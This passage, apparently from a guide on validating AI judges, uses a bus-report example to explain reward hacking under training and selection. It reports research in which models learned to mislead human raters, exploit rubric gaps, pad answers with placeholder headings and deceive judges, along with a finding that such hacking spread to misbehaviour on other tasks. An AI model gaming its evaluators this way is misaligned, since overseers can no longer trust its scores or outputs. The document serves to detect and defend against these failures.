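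Some items, such as the choice between cleaner air and lower fares, should not have a single trusted answer, and forcing agreement on them can make the answers less useful. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe researchers who wanted consistent ratings of television violence. The raters agreed, but their ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have agreed with.

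A person may find two answers to the same question reasonable. Suppose an official and a model both judge "yes" and "no" to be defensible answers to "Does the report treat the fare rise fairly?" If each must choose one, the official may say "yes" and the model "no", so they appear to disagree even though their judgments are the same.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied this problem with nine models and 11 rating tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They found that a judge chosen for its agreement with such forced answers could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by their method, which lets people mark every answer they consider reasonable. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers had only people's forced answers and had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions.

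Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option for judges to use whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, judges can mark all the answers they would accept. If the department already has forced answers, it doesn't need to start again, because in the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items worked almost as well as having the full set. If it has only forced answers, it should compare how often people and the model choose each option instead of comparing the model with the majority.

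The department should also look at each group separately. A model could match most officials on the fare question but consistently miss the concerns of passengers on low incomes. For this reason, Omar and colleagues suggest running their replacement test within each group.

### An acceptance checklist

The department should set its thresholds before it sees the results, and set stricter ones where a mistake would do more harm. The numbers below are illustrative.

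| Test | Threshold for using the procedure |
|---|---|
| Serious planted faults | Catches at least 45 of 50, including some of every type |
| Known-good work | Rejects no more than 5 of 50 |
| Hard items and new subjects | Catches at most 10 percentage points fewer faults than on ordinary items |
| Simpler alternatives | Makes fewer mistakes than the engineer alone or the model alone on the same items |
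| Corrected pass rate | Has a 95% margin of no more than 10 points either way |
| Replacing a person | The model passes a replacement test on about 100 items, with a margin chosen beforehand |
| Questions with several reasonable answers | At least 90% of the model's answers are ones that experts accept |
| Later outcomes | About 80% of the events that judges call 80% likely happen |

Passing one of these tests can still leave a lot of doubt. A procedure that catches 45 of 50 planted faults could have a true detection rate from about 79% to 96%. If a missed fault could leave passengers stranded in the cold, the department should use more items or have the engineer check every winter claim regardless of the score. It should also repeat the tests when it changes the model, the instructions or the people.

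## When outputs are trained to satisfy their judges

So far the department has judged reports from a finished AI system, so its verdicts have not changed how the system writes. The system's developer could also use the same model judge for training. The system would write several reports on each question, the judge would score them, and the training program would adjust the system to write more like the high-scoring ones. This is *reinforcement learning*, and the score is the *reward*. Over many rounds, the system can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns more reward without doing the task better.

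*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many rounds, but a bias, such as one towards long reports, pushes the system in the same direction every time.

### Picking the highest of many scores

Selection can cause the same problem without training. Suppose the system writes many bus reports and the department keeps the one its judge scores highest. Suppose also that 99% of the reports are ordinary. Their true quality is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 out of 10, and the judge scores them accurately. The other 1% contain an impressive but invented table of winter trials. Their true quality is 3, but the judge gives them 10. The table shows averages for these illustrative numbers.

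| Reports to choose from | Judge's score for the chosen report | Its true quality | Chance that it has the invented table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 4% |
| 20 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 18% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 63% |
| 500 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 99% |

On average, the highest-scoring of four reports is better than one picked at random, but the highest-scoring of 100 is worse, despite its higher score. The judge scores 99% of all reports correctly, so a gold set of 100 random reports would have a 37% chance of containing none that it gets wrong. Training repeats this selection many times and can make a rare kind of report common.

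Even without such extreme mistakes, overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge picks the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but choosing its highest-scored answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would give. Much of the correlation came from questions on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score 67% of the time.

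In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking the judge directly which was better raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. The benefit was less consistent with four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking out the verified piece of work when it appeared with several flawed ones than with just one. Some of that drop is expected, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options.

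### When people's approval is the reward

Developers have long trained models on human preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and a language model is trained to produce outputs with higher predicted approval.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models to satisfy human judges makes their outputs better or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared these judgments with known answers, for outputs from before and after training.

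| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The programming result can't be explained by judges trying less hard, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

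It is doubtful that ordinary training has effects this large. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code in their ICLR Blogposts post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check the answer. The model in training saw only a short extract, which lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions.

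Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for the first row of the table with the full story and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study found no improvement. With the newer model but the old extracts, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain seems to have come from adding the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, but they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the programming problems. They agree that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people.

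The bus report could have the same fault. A judge that scores it without opening the sources can reward only how convincing it sounds, and training a model to satisfy that judge will tend to produce convincing reports, whether or not they are true.

### When a rubric is the reward

A rubric gives the judge specific things to look for, but a model can learn to exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's gaps during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. They then checked the results with three leading models that were not used in the training.

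At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, which is a good reason to split such criteria.

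Using a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

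The outside judges may simply have disliked the longer answers. The researchers had compared these judges with human graders only on individual criteria, not on overall preferences. But the drop in factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste. A model trained on a similar rubric could write a bus report that mentions every topic on the list but gets more of them wrong.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how this can develop over time. They trained a model on medical rubrics and regularly scored its answers to a separate set of health questions with both the training judge and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

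When one judge's score falls while the other's rises, the judges are responding differently to what the model has learned. A difference in strictness can't explain this, because a judge that always scored ten points lower would still show a rise whenever the other did. The size of the gap between the scores proves little, since one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors could also be changing, so they looked at the answers too. Late in training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

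Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. For the largest model they tested, leaving out about half raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on health questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Scores still fell after their peak. On the science questions, ordinary training had reached 67.5% at its best, so stopping it at that point would have helped more than leaving out criteria did.

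Developers cannot reliably identify a safe training judge by testing it on ordinary outputs. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that judges with similar test results could have very different effects when used to provide training rewards. People can also manipulate model judges deliberately, so a high score deserves extra scrutiny when whoever produced the output stood to gain from it.

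### How much room a correctness measure leaves

Training puts the same pressure on correctness measures, but some leave much less room for reward hacking. When a checker verifies the whole proof, a model can exploit little besides a badly chosen formal statement, a hidden assumption or a fault in the checker, however many attempts it makes.

A wrong program can earn a reward much more easily when it has to pass only a few tests. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program had to pass only the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem, so it could earn full reward while failing all the others. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

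The depot timetable with its 40 requirements falls in between. If the reward checks only two of them, training can produce timetables that break the other 38. If it checks all 40, the main danger is a requirement nobody wrote down, such as time for drivers to rest. A reward for citing real sources will reduce made-up citations, but it may produce citations to real sources that don't support the claims.

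The damage may also spread beyond the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learned to exploit the rewards in coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated tasks.

### Training judges on people's reasons

One response is to improve the judge by training it on people's written critiques as well as their choices. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so rewarding it only for choosing correctly also rewards bad reasons.

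*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., January 2026) found that model judges often choose the same answer as people but give different reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people's choice, its critique didn't match their main reasons 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 34%. The researchers rewarded their own judge for choosing correctly and added a bonus if its critique made the same main points as a person's. They trained a second model to predict this bonus for the many comparisons that had no human critique.

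On seven tests of agreement with preferred answers, a judge with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives an average of 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The difference was more striking when the judges picked the best of several computer programs, which the researchers then ran against tests. The table shows the percentage of chosen programs that passed.

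| Programs to choose from | Judge trained on choices only | Judge also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

The first judge did slightly worse when it had more programs to choose from, while the second did much better. This is good evidence because the tests, not another judge, decided which programs were right. But on mathematics problems, the second judge's advantage with eight answers was only 1.6 points.

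In October, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made more detailed use of human critiques. They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a critique. From these, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of each comparison should make. A second helper then marked each point as covered, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. The critique's score is:

score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × misstated)

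If a critique of two bus reports covers three points, misses one and misstates one, it scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. The judge earns this score as a bonus only if it chooses the right report. If it chooses the wrong report in every attempt, it tries again using a list of the points it missed or misstated.

On seven tests, the judges trained this way averaged 69.2% with one base model and 70.3% with the other, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% for judges trained on choices alone. The January method made almost no difference, scoring 66.3% and 67.2%. Li and colleagues ran that method themselves, with different base models and data than its inventors used, and may not have tuned it as well.

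Both teams also used their judges to train other models. Four leading model judges preferred the answers of the model trained with the January judge in 52% of comparisons and the answers of a model trained with a choices-only judge in 39%. The October team also tested how well a model followed instructions when a program could check the results. The model's score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% after training with their judge but fell to 83.7% with a choices-only judge.

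These training runs lasted only 100 steps. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the decline began after about 200 steps. The new judges may therefore still fail under longer training, though steps in different experiments are not strictly comparable. The January method also made each step of training the judge take 17–26% longer, not counting the work of collecting critiques.

Learning from people's reasons can also teach a judge to miss the errors those people miss. If none of the engineers who write critiques notices that someone entered Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, the judge gets no bonus for pointing it out. It may even get a smaller bonus if its critique covers that error instead of the points the engineers made.

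### Checks from outside the training

Developers can also keep some judges out of training and use them only to check its progress. Yang and colleagues ran such a check every 20 training steps. Their outside judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every output. Mahmoud and colleagues used three outside judges, which raised the cost further but made the result less dependent on any one judge.

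Model judges can fail even when the outputs weren't trained to satisfy them. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that scored very well with a stronger judge used to check the training. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash when GPT-4.1 was the judge. But when the researchers read its outputs, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of writing well.

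If developers use an outside judge to pick the best version of a model, that judge's mistakes also influence the result, so they should keep another judge for the final test. Rewards that work without an answer key, such as peer prediction, need outside checks for the same reason.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers would be without it. Early in training this difference shrinks, as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising.

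Disagreement between judges is another useful sign, especially when it grows during training. The developer of the bus-report system could have one judge apply the rubric and another compare whole reports without it. If the first increasingly prefers new reports and the second prefers old ones, the developer should pause the training and have people read both sets. The second judge roughly doubles the cost of each check, and some disagreements will only reflect differences of taste. Agreement is only weak reassurance, because both judges may make the same errors.

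People should also audit outputs during training, and spend longer on each than the three to ten minutes Wen and colleagues allowed. They should read a random sample to estimate overall quality and a separate sample of the highest-scoring outputs to look for exploited mistakes. In the earlier example, about ten of 1,000 reports would contain the invented table. A random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 82% of the time, but the 20 highest-scoring reports would include all ten. If an engineer needs four hours to check a report against its sources, checking those 20 will take 80 hours.
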